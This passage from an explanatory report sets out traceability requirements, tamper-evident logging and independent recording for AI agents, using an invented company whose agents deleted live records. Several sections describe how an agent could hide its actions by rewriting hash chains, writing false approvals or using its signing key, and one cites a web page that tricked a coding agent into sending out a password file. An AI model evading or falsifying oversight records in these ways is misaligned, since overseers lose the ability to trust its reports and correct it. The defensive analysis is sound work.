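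| Close it with an assumption | Closed, assuming that the gap came from a power cut no agent could cause or detect. Reopen if any unmatched deletion falls outside the power cut |
| Restrict the agents | Agents can mark live records for deletion but can't remove them. Staff remove marked records after 30 days |
| Accept the risk | Operations director accepts up to 203 violations per 10,000 deletions until 31 March, or until the model changes |

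Keeping the hazard open is the most accurate choice, because the team hasn't shown that the mitigation works. This is easy to defend while the agents are switched off, or for a short period if the entry has an owner and a deadline. It is much harder to defend if the agents keep deleting live records while the entry stays open for a year, because the company is then accepting the risk without anyone having signed for it.

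A stated assumption can justify closing a hazard when it is specific and the team has evidence for it and has logged what would prove it wrong. The assumption about the power cut meets these conditions if the times of the cut match those of the unmatched deletions. The assumption that agents behave the same way when nobody is logging them does not meet the conditions, especially if the agents can affect the logging. The team has to state the assumption in the entry itself, because a later reader who sees only "closed" would think the approvals were a proven mitigation.

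Restricting the agents is often the best choice, because the team then has less to prove about their behaviour. If the agents can only mark records for deletion, a mistaken command does no lasting damage for 30 days. The American standard reserves its lowest probability level, "Eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur, and training and warnings are not enough to reach it. The company could claim that level for deletions by agents only if it had removed every way for them to delete live records. It would still need a complete list of the agents' credentials, and staff would have to check the marked records before removing them. These restrictions make the service slower, which may defeat the purpose of using agents for urgent work.

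Acceptance suits a risk that the company understands but can't reduce at a reasonable cost. Whoever accepts the risk should answer for the possible loss and should see both figures, 3 and 203. If the company can restore any deleted record from a backup within an hour, accepting the higher figure for three months could be sensible. If one deletion could end the business, or the harm would fall on customers who don't know about it, the operations director's signature isn't enough. The American standard requires users to agree to serious and high risks, which suggests that the company should at least ask the departments whose data is at stake.

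The company also could not treat the unmatched deletions as harmless by default under the standard's rule for incomplete evidence. The standard bases the amount of analysis and testing a team must do on the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. If the team doesn't finish that work, it must document the software's contribution to the risk at a set level, and the programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk.

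For example, suppose a bad deletion could cost the company $5 million, which the standard classes as "Critical". If the agents can delete records with no chance for anyone to intervene, they count as autonomous, and unfinished work makes the risk "High". If a human has to complete each command and independent safeguards protect against failure, unfinished work makes the risk only "Medium". The company therefore needs its approval records even to establish which level applies. The standard's categories are meant for software that controls hardware, so they don't fit a customer database exactly. But the principle that missing evidence raises the recorded risk would suit agents well.

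These choices can also be combined. The invented company would probably do best to have the agents mark records for deletion rather than delete them, keep the hazard open while the developers explain the 204 unmatched deletions, and have the operations director accept the small remaining risk until the developers finish.

It is unclear whether any organisation has published a hazard log for an AI agent that shows how the organisation made such a choice. The *UK Core Hazard Log* could hold the necessary information, since it records mitigations, refers to supporting evidence and tracks the status of actions. But it covers health data formats, whose developers don't have to consider whether the system might have influenced its own records.

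## Traceability requirements derived from the catalogue entries

Before the invented company can set requirements for its records, it has to decide how to classify a missing record in its hazard log. An unauthorised deletion of live records is plainly a hazard, but the lack of a log entry for a deletion is harder to classify because it doesn't itself injure anyone or destroy any data.

### Missing records as a hazard of their own

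Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from their causes, so they would probably object to a team copying OWASP's T8 directly into the hazard log. They give "brake failure not annunciated" as an example of a cause that analysts mistake for a hazard, and "deletion not logged" looks like the same mistake.

But a loss, in their sense, can be harm to anything people value. A bank that must explain every payment to a regulator values the explanation, so "the system makes payments that nobody can account for" could count as a hazard. The invented company's customers care about their data but very little about the company's logs, so the case for treating untraceable actions as a hazard is much weaker there.

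Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat a missing record as a hazard. They built a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses, then applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to tools of that kind. The hazards they found include a model call that the tool never logs and two results that come from different model versions with no indication of the difference. They turned the hazards into eight principles, one of which requires an audit log of every model call, and linked each principle to the code that enforces it.

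Language models also analysed the tool's own design, to test whether the same principles would emerge. A strong pair of models recovered all eight and a weaker pair recovered three. This result could be circular because the models had the principles in their instructions, but a control without any principles raised the most traceability hazards. Models evidently raise missing logs readily when they analyse an AI tool. That doesn't settle whether missing logs should be classed as a hazard, though the label suits this tool better than most because an engineer can't rely on a safety analysis if nobody can establish its origin.

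### Missing records as lost feedback

Treating a missing record as lost feedback is more useful to the invented company. The company's safety team is a controller, and suspending the agents is one of its control actions. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* explains, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller doesn't take the action, or takes it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. The most obvious unsafe case is that the team doesn't suspend the agents while one is deleting live records without authority.

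The analyst then works backwards to why the team might fail to act. The STPA handbook lists several ways a controller can end up with a false picture of the process, and most of OWASP's cases fit them:

| Why the team doesn't act | Example | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information doesn't exist | The copilot whose actions the company never logged | Completeness |
| Someone removes it before it arrives | The erased log of a break-in | Integrity, independence |
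| It is wrong | The manipulated payment records | Integrity, independence |
| It arrives too late | None among OWASP's six cases | Fast access |
| It is correct, but the team misreads it | OpenAI's staff and the alert of 27 June | Context |

The comparison shows a gap in T8, because a complete and accurate log that reaches the team two days late cannot help them stop an agent.

An analysis of this kind produces a record-keeping requirement only if its list of stakeholders includes someone who needs the record. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It lists what each stakeholder values and defines losses as failures to protect those values. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other people at a meeting value prompt news, so a late notice is also a loss. The paper derives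 two requirements, that emails must leave out private details and that the agent must promptly notify everyone after a change, and neither concerns records. If the stakeholders had included a manager who asks a week later why the agent moved a meeting, the analysis would also have produced a requirement to record the agent's reasons.

Courts and insurers also use records, often years after the event. An analyst can include them as controllers, since Leveson and Thomas count law and insurance among the ways society controls safety. But it seems odd to call them controllers of a database, and many analysts probably won't think to include them.

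### Missing records as a failed assumption

Several entries in the hazard log can depend on the same records, so the log also needs to list the assumptions to monitor. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind a safe design and monitoring each one for signs that it no longer holds. They call these signs assumption-based leading indicators.

The designers of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision, assumed that all aircraft carry a working transponder, and TCAS doesn't display an aircraft without one. An agent that acts outside the logged tools is invisible to a safety team in much the same way. An assumption can also lead to an accident when nobody monitors whether it still holds. Engineers at a chemical company decided in the 1970s that a certain catalyst was inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's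 plants had explosions related to it. The designers of a new plant still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

The invented company could write its assumption like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Every live deletion leaves a record that links it to one agent, one person and one approval |
| Hazards that depend on it | Unauthorised deletion; deletion of the wrong customer's records |
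| Indicator | Share of deletions in the database's account log without a matching record, checked daily |
| Response | Above 7 in 10,000, reopen both hazards and limit the agents to marking records |

In most hazard logs, it seems best to record a missing record as a broken assumption. This avoids an entry with no accident attached, and it reopens every hazard that relied on the assumption. The control-loop analysis is still the better way to work out what the records should contain and how quickly they must arrive. A separate hazard makes sense only for an organisation, like the bank, whose stakeholders would count the missing explanation as a loss.

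### What combined safety and security methods do with repudiation

Engineers have tried for years to bring security threats into safety analysis, mostly for cars and industrial plants, but repudiation tends to be dropped in the process. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines the car industry's hazard analysis with STRIDE, which includes repudiation in its list of threats. According to *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017), the analyst then rates each threat by how critical it is and by the resources and know-how an attacker needs. Only threats with a criticality above 2, which may violate a safety goal, go forward to the safety analysis. A missing record would rarely qualify, because it doesn't make a car brake or steer.

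Three of the other six methods in that survey start from a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can combine to cause an accident. The analyst attaches each attack to the failures it could also cause. A missing record causes none of these failures, so the analyst can't attach it to the tree. A fourth method, FMVEA, multiplies severity by probability and would presumably give a missing record a low score.

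*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) compares HEAVENS, which also uses STRIDE, with an older method. HEAVENS rates financial, operational and privacy effects as well as safety, so a threat that injures nobody can still score highly. *SaSeVAL* (2021) keeps STRIDE's repudiation category and translates it into attacks on messages, such as replaying or delaying a message or denying having sent it.

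Even a method that keeps repudiation can therefore miss an agent whose log lacks the name of the person who made the request. A company that enters T8 into one of these methods should check that it still appears in the results, and rate it by the most severe hazard whose evidence depends on the records.

### Seven requirements and their tests

Each requirement follows from a particular failure. Attribution is necessary because twelve agents shared one login, and completeness is necessary because the copilot had no log. Integrity is required because payment records were manipulated, and retention is required because a deletion went unnoticed for 45 days. Independence is needed because agents could write to the approval file. Investigators need context because two causes produced identical outputs, and they need access because they had to ask someone else for every file.

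Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" where a requirement needs a number that nobody has chosen yet, which at least makes the gap visible. The numbers below apply only to the invented company, and another company would need to choose its own.

| Requirement | Wording | Acceptance test | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each live deletion has exactly one record, which identifies the agent, the person and the approval | Delete 1,000 numbered dummy records and match each to its record | Separate agent identities and recorded grants of authority: Australian Signals Directorate. One record per deletion: inferred |
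| Completeness | At most 7 in 10,000 live deletions lack a record | The same test with 4,300 deletions, including crashes and failed calls | Comprehensive logging: OWASP. The limit: inferred |
| Integrity | The team detects any altered, removed or added entry within a day | An engineer secretly changes 20 entries | Signed, immutable logs: OWASP. The deadline: inferred |
| Retention | Every kind of record lasts more than 95 days | Retrieve records that are 95 days old and rehearse a preservation order | Inferred from the retention condition and quarterly checks |
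| Independence | No agent can write, delete or switch off its own records | Using the agents' credentials, try to hide a deletion | No write access to logs: Australian Signals Directorate. Switching off: inferred |
| Context | Investigators can reconstruct the model's complete input for each deletion | Investigators sort 40 staged deletions by cause | Complete inputs: Ezell and colleagues. The test: inferred |
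| Access | Investigators receive all records of a deletion within one working day | Request the records of a random deletion without warning | Logs that people can read: Australian Signals Directorate. The deadline: inferred |

The test for attribution needs a source of truth other than the logs. An engineer puts 1,000 dummy customers with unique numbers into the live table and fixes in advance which person will request each deletion and which agent will carry it out. Afterwards the engineer compares that list with the numbers missing from the table and with the records. The comparison has to run in both directions:

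| Mismatch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A customer is gone and there is no record | The log is incomplete |
| A customer is gone and there are two records | The software logged a retry twice, or two agents claim one deletion |
| There is a record, but the customer is still in the table | The software logged a failed deletion as a success, or the entry is false |
| The single record has the wrong agent or person | An identity changed somewhere in the delegation chain |

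A perfect score on 1,000 deletions sounds convincing, but it isn't enough for the completeness requirement. By the same rule that the safety team used for clean deletions, the 95% upper bound on the share of missing records is 3/1,000, or 30 in 10,000. To show that no more than 7 in 10,000 are missing, the engineer needs:

3 / 0.0007 ≈ 4,300 deletions without a mismatch

If one record is missing, the 3 in this formula becomes about 4.7, and the test has to grow to roughly 6,800 deletions with no further mismatch. A script can issue the requests, so neither test size is a great burden.

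The mix of deletions matters as much as their number. If only 50 of the 4,300 involve a tool that crashes halfway, then even if all 50 are recorded, up to 3/50, or 6%, of such deletions could still go unrecorded. Records are likely to go missing during crashes, retries and twenty simultaneous sessions, so the engineer should include far more of these cases than would occur on an ordinary day.

For the context test, someone stages 40 deletions on an isolated copy. Half follow from an instruction planted in a customer's file and half from an ambiguous request, and all leave the same outputs. Investigators who didn't see the set-up then name the cause of each. Guessing would get about 20 right. The company could require 36, which guessing would reach less than once in ten million attempts. A low score wouldn't reveal which record was missing, but the investigators could probably say what they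 had looked for and not found.

Independence is the hardest requirement to test. If a test agent tries to hide a deletion and fails, a more capable agent might still succeed, and the next model may be more capable. An engineer should therefore also list everything the agents' credentials permit and confirm that none of it gives them a path to the log store. Doshi and colleagues similarly argue that something independent of the agent should intercept every tool call and apply the rules, rather than "hoping the agent will follow".

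### Stopping when recording fails

If the log store goes down while an agent is working and the agent carries on, its actions will be untraceable. Stopping the agent avoids this, but work piles up, and anyone who can break the log store can shut down every agent in the company.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human in uncertain situations. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which agents keep partly working when some functions fail. Both are sensible, but the guidance doesn't specify which should apply when logging fails.

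For a deletion, the answer is nearly always to stop. The deletion tool can enforce this by the order in which it works:

1. It writes the request to the log, with the agent, the person and the approval.
2. It waits until the log store confirms the entry.
3. It runs the command.
4. It writes the result.

If the log store is down, the tool stops at the second step. If the tool crashes during the third, the log contains a request without a result, and an investigator knows to check whether the records still exist. This also covers a deletion so large that it crashes the tool before it can write anything. Doshi and colleagues propose a "mustlist" of required steps. Their mustlist makes the calendar agent send an email after every change, and a similar rule could require a confirmed log entry before every deletion.

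However, stopping isn't always safe. According to Leveson and Thomas, failing to take a control action, or taking it too late, can be as unsafe as taking the wrong one. For example, if a bank's agent waits twenty minutes for the log store to recover before blocking a card reported stolen, a thief can use the card in the meantime.

The choice depends on what the record is worth. Let q be the probability that the action is wrong, U the loss from a wrong action without a record, R the loss from a wrong action with one, and C the cost of waiting. The agent should wait if:

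q × (U − R) > C

With a record, the company can find a mistake sooner and undo it, so R is usually smaller than U. The figures below are invented, with q at 1 in 1,000 for both agents:

| | Delete customer records | Block a stolen card |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action without a record (U) | $100,000 | $500 |
| Wrong action with a record (R) | $2,000 | $100 |
| Expected value of the record, q × (U − R) | $98 | $0.40 |
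| Cost of waiting twenty minutes (C) | $1 | $50 |
| Decision | Wait | Act |
| Value of q at which the decision changes | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 8 |

The last row is more useful than the exact costs. The deletion should wait even if mistakes are far rarer than the company thinks, and the bank should keep blocking cards unless more than one block in eight is wrong.

This calculation assumes the breakdown happens by chance. If an agent, or an attacker who controls one, can cause the breakdown, the actions that follow are much more likely to be wrong, and q could well exceed 1 in 8. An exception for urgent work also gives either of them a reason to break the log. The bank should therefore decide in advance which actions may go ahead without the main log, and include only those it can reverse. It could cap them at, say, 50 blocks per breakdown and send a minimal record of each to a separate store.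 The agent shouldn't decide what counts as urgent. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators to determine when an agent needs human approval.

When the checks in Tetteh and colleagues' tool find errors, the tool blocks the versions of a report that would go to other people but still writes the engineer's own copy. An engineer can override the block by giving a reason, which the tool stores word for word. This arrangement is also worth copying. While the log store is down, the invented company's agents could keep reading and drafting, and hold back only the commands that change live data.

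The log store may also fail while an agent is partway through a task. If the agent has moved half of a customer's orders to a new table, stopping at once leaves the orders split between two tables. The tool should either finish that unit of work from a log entry it has already confirmed or roll it back.

### Legal duties to keep records

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the system's users. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance notes, mistakenly presents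 much the same list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The requirement covers only logs under the provider's control, and data protection law can override it. BAUER GROUP's notes give the same six months under Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Six months would cover the 95 days the invented company needs, but a company that checks its data once a year needs more than 368 days (365 + 3).

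None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties in Chapter III, which includes Articles 12, 19 and 26, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. An agent that tidies a customer database probably isn't high-risk, so the invented company may never have a duty under these articles.

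Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, belongs to a different chapter, so the same postponement may not cover it. It generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report after they learn of an incident, and less for the gravest cases. It also requires them to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. An agent's memory presumably counts as part of the system, and it can change every time the agent runs.

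Outside the AI Act, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. This gives a maker of agents a financial reason to be able to find its logs. But the directive compensates only individuals, and not for data they use professionally, so a business that lost 600 customer records would have to rely on its contracts.

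UN Regulation 157 is much more concrete. It governs cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver's input, and requires a recorder for events such as activation, deactivation, requests that the driver take over and emergency manoeuvres. After a crash, investigators mainly need to know whether the driver or the system was in control, and they can tell from a short list of timed events. The driver can activate the system only if the recorder is working, which is a published precedent for refusing to start a system without a log. Once the car is moving, an abrupt halt could cause a crash, so the regulation usually has the system ask the driver to take over.

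| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs suited to the system's purpose | Which agent acted, on whose authority, and with which inputs |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | At least six months' retention | Logs that a model provider or tool vendor controls |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents, with the evidence intact | How to freeze an agent's memory and tools |
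| ISO/IEC 24970 | A common basis for logging events in AI systems | How many missing records are acceptable |
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of relevant evidence | Which evidence should exist in the first place |
| UN Regulation 157 | A fixed list of timed driving events | Any system with more than one possible author per action |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures, it argues, come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs don't capture. This is sound engineering advice and agrees with the invented company's experience. It is less certain as a reading of the law, because Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended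 purpose", and a regulator could accept much less.

### Privacy, storage and the burden of review

A log that meets all seven requirements is also a detailed record of people's lives. In an example from Doshi et al., a calendar agent moves a work meeting because the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and emails the reason to a colleague. Even if the email had been discreet, a complete log of the agent's inputs would contain the title of the appointment, and everyone with access to the log could read it.

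Tetteh and colleagues' tool leaves the text of prompts and responses out of the log by default. For each model call, it records the time, the model, its settings, and the length and hash of the prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and practically any change to the text produces a different code. An engineer who still has the prompt can use the hash to show that the tool sent it, but nobody can recover the prompt from the hash. Such a log would support integrity but fail the context requirement, because investigators couldn't search it for a planted instruction. Hashing also protects short entries poorly. If the invented company stored a hash of each clerk's name, anyone with a staff list could hash all thirty names and compare the results with the log.

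Redaction has a similar drawback. A filter that removes customers' notes from the log would protect the customers but might remove the note that caused the deletion. Replacing only names and numbers with pseudonyms loses less information. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to label its data as private or public and to mark whether it contains personal details, with "unsure" as a permitted answer. They designed the labels to block leaks, but a logging system could also use them to decide what to mask.

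Storage is less of an obstacle than it looks. An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 4 kilobytes, then saving the complete input every time takes:

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 4 × 1,275 = 5,100 kilobytes

Saving each new piece once, with a list of the pieces that made up each input, takes about 4 × 50 = 200 kilobytes per task, less than a twenty-fifth of the space needed to save every input in full. At 200 tasks a day, that is about 15 gigabytes a year instead of 372. Storing even 372 gigabytes would cost a small company very little, though the cost would be noticeable for a company with a million tasks a day. The list has to be exact because an application may shorten or summarise earlier messages, and investigators need what the model actually received.

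People's time is scarcer than disk space. Reviewing each of the 10,204 deletions since the restart would take 340 hours at two minutes each. If a program matched deletions to approvals first, a reviewer could check the 204 unmatched ones in about seven hours. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the matched deletions, since matching errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

Most of the conflict between privacy and traceability comes from keeping everything for the same time and showing it to the same people. The invented company could separate the records:

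| Records | Retention | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, person, time, command and approval | 400 days | The safety team |
| Complete inputs and reasoning traces | 100 days | Two named investigators, only together |
| All records of an open incident | Until the team closes the incident | The investigators on the case |

The company should also log each time someone views the inputs, and tell its staff who can see what. Under this arrangement, if someone discovers a bad deletion after 150 days, the company can still establish which agent ran the command and who asked for it, but probably not why the agent chose it. The safety team should record that limit in the hazard log next to the assumption about records, so that whoever closes a hazard knows how long the evidence about causes will last.

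## Tamper-evident logs and independent recording

The invented company wants to detect any altered, removed or added log entry within a day and to prevent agents from writing their own records. Standard cryptography can expose most changes to a finished log, but it can't supply entries that were never written, so the company also has to decide where to record its agents' actions and who should record them.

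### A chain of three log entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the company had chained its log on the morning of the deletion. The codes below are made up and much shorter than real hashes.

| i | Entry e(i) | Previous hash h(i−1) | Hash h(i) |
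|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, coordinating agent sends a subtask to database agent 7 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:42, database agent 7 deletes 600 rows | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | 10:43, database agent 7 reports that the job is complete | 9c07 | b52e |

If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains 9c07 as its previous hash, but the entry now above it has the hash 3fa1. Changing 9c07 to 3fa1 in entry 3 doesn't hide the deletion, because H(3fa1, e(3)) gives, say, 61d4, which doesn't match entry 3's stored hash, b52e. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, keeps a log of this kind. Its checker reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or a changed entry.

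If a chained log has three entries, deleting the third leaves no trace because the first two are still a valid chain. This matters for agents because an agent that tries to hide an action right after taking it would be deleting the latest entry.

Anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild the chain. After deleting entry 2, they can change the previous hash in entry 3 to 3fa1 and store 61d4 as entry 3's own hash. The formula uses no secret, so a script could do the same for any number of later entries, and the resulting chain would be as valid as the original.

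In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. These rates must apply only to an attacker who doesn't recompute the later hashes, because a chain with no outside reference exposes none of the logs rebuilt with recomputed hashes.

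The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where nobody with access to the log can change it. If the company sends b52e to its auditor at 10:44, any later change to the three entries will produce a final hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected. If the company sends a copy every hour on the hour, an agent that deletes new records at 10:05 has 55 minutes to rewrite the log before the next copy goes out.

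### Signatures and outside witnesses

A program signs an entry by combining it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Someone without the private key can't alter a signed entry or rebuild a chain of signed entries, but they can still delete entries from the end, because the remaining signatures stay valid.

How far a signed record can be trusted depends largely on who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. But the company that operates the software has the key and could forge any receipt.

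Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale helps identify unprotected logs, but a log that an agent signs with its own key is probably weaker evidence than an unsigned log in a store the agent can't access.

An outside witness holds the latest hash for people who don't trust the log's owner. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes two established kinds of witness. A timestamping service issues a signed token showing that a hash existed at a certain time. A transparency log, like the public one for website certificates, lets anyone check that its operator only adds entries. The paper notes that if the agents' operator also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust that operator.

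Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, which they recommend when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a witness. They estimate that storing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and that would suit the invented company. The blockchain holds only hashes, so if the company lost the log itself, the hash would prove that a log had existed but not what was in it.

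*aiAuthZ* allows personal data to be deleted from a chained log while the chain stays valid. It encrypts sensitive content and chains only hashes of it. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, keeps the rows and records the deletion in the chain. The invented company could delete its agents' complete inputs this way after 100 days and still prove until day 400 that each deletion took place.

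### Proving one entry in a million with 20 hashes

To check one early entry in a plain hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every later hash. In a log of a million entries, that could take almost a million hashes, and the company would also have to hand over the other entries.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries:

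h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor entry 3, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. The proof needs one hash from each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a million entries need:

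log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, or 20 hashes

The proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, so it takes 640 bytes, and it reveals nothing readable about the other 999,999 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

Such a proof shows that an entry is in the log. It can't show that the log contains every deletion.

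### False and missing entries in a valid log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that sealing a log cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one history, the agent sent emails a and b, both with approval. In another, it also sent c without approval and left it out of the log. The logs are identical, so a check that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both histories, and a verdict of "true" would be wrong for the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hash don't change this, because they cover only the entries the company submitted.

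In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and made the agent's scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They also found gaps in the logs that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the scaffolding rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The scaffolding rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved logs looked complete, and signing them would not have revealed the gaps.

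A signature is also worthless if the agent can use the signing key. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, points out that a recorder inside the agent's program shares the agent's memory and settings. Maxwell instead puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. This program signs a receipt for each call and removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools. If the key is in a file, the recorder also needs its own user account or container so that untrusted code on the same machine can't read the file. The PocketOS agent found its access token in an unrelated file, and an agent could find a signing key the same way.

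OWASP advises organisations to require "AI-generated logs to be cryptographically signed and immutable". The advice works well against later changes and poorly against the other cases:

| Case | Result in a signed, immutable log |
|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry | The storage refuses the edit, or the signature exposes it |
| A company never logs its copilot's actions | There is nothing to sign |
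| An agent adds an approval that no human gave | The false approval becomes permanent, with a valid signature |
| An agent can use the signing key | It can add any number of false entries, though it can't remove old ones |

The phrase "AI-generated logs" is ambiguous. If it means logs that an agent writes about itself, signing them preserves the agent's account whether or not it is true. It would be safer for OWASP to recommend that something outside the agent's control write the log and hold the signing key.

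Zhao examined a September 2026 IETF draft on agents' identities that requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft's required fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log of deletions could therefore satisfy the draft without showing whether an agent had deleted six rows or 600.

### Four places to record an action

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
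|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Prompts, responses, available reasoning, and the tool calls the program reports | Side effects of shell commands; anything the program leaves out |
| At a gateway between agent and tools | Every request that passes through, with its arguments and result | Requests that take another route; what the tool really did |
| In the operating system | Processes, files and network connections on that machine | The reason for an action; effects inside remote services |
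| At the receiving tool | The request that arrived and the change it caused | The original request; actions elsewhere |

For most agents, the only record of their actions is kept inside the program. Dai and colleagues audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that only the scaffolding wrote the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log.

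A gateway is usually the easiest addition. Maxwell's gateway has to distinguish calls that succeeded, calls that the tool reported as failed, calls that the tool rejected before running them, and calls during which the tool crashed. It did so correctly in 40 staged calls. But if the agent can also open a shell or contact websites directly, the gateway doesn't record what the agent does there. It also can't detect when a tool falsely reports success.

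Operating-system tracing covers many routes that bypass a gateway. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, and records the processes the agent starts and the files it opens. It links an action to a model response if the action came from the agent's own processes, followed within a fraction of a second, or used the same file names or commands. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a password file to an outside server, and the trace showed the whole sequence from the page to the transfer.

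These links break when an action is delayed. Suppose a database agent writes a deletion script and schedules it for midnight. The operating system's scheduler runs the script long after the agent has finished, so the deletion looks unrelated to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label for the original model exchange to every file the agent writes. A process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In the paper's test, the label connected a malicious script to the exchange that had produced it, although the scheduler was set to run the script an hour later.

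Bao and colleagues report only two such case studies and haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing. Labels can also spread too widely, since half the processes on a machine may eventually read something an agent has touched. Their tool limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt, but they acknowledge the risk remains.

The tool that an agent calls is in the best position to record what actually changed. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the tool signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The tool encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner, whose public key is in the agent's authorisation token, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge or alter the receipt. If someone steals the tool's key and backdates receipts,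 the log's own timestamps show when those receipts arrived.

Figuera compares Sello with several other receipt systems and finds that in most of them the agent's platform or a gateway under the operator's control holds the key. Figuera judges the other systems by the four properties of Figuera's own design, but who holds the key is the right question to ask about any of them. Figuera acknowledges that an agent can avoid receipts by not using tools that issue them, that a tool can collude with the operator, and that tool providers currently have little reason to adopt the protocol. The invented company doesn't need to wait for providers to adopt it, because it runs its own database and can protect the account log itself.

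### Comparing two records

The engineer who tests attribution checks that every planned deletion appears in the log and that every logged deletion is on the list of planned ones. A program can compare two independent records of live work in the same way. An action that appears only in the agent's log may still be genuine, because the independent record can have gaps too.

A mismatch doesn't always show who was responsible. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails and the mail gateway lists four, all from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves open who sent the fourth email and recommends that the gateway also record which program sends each message.

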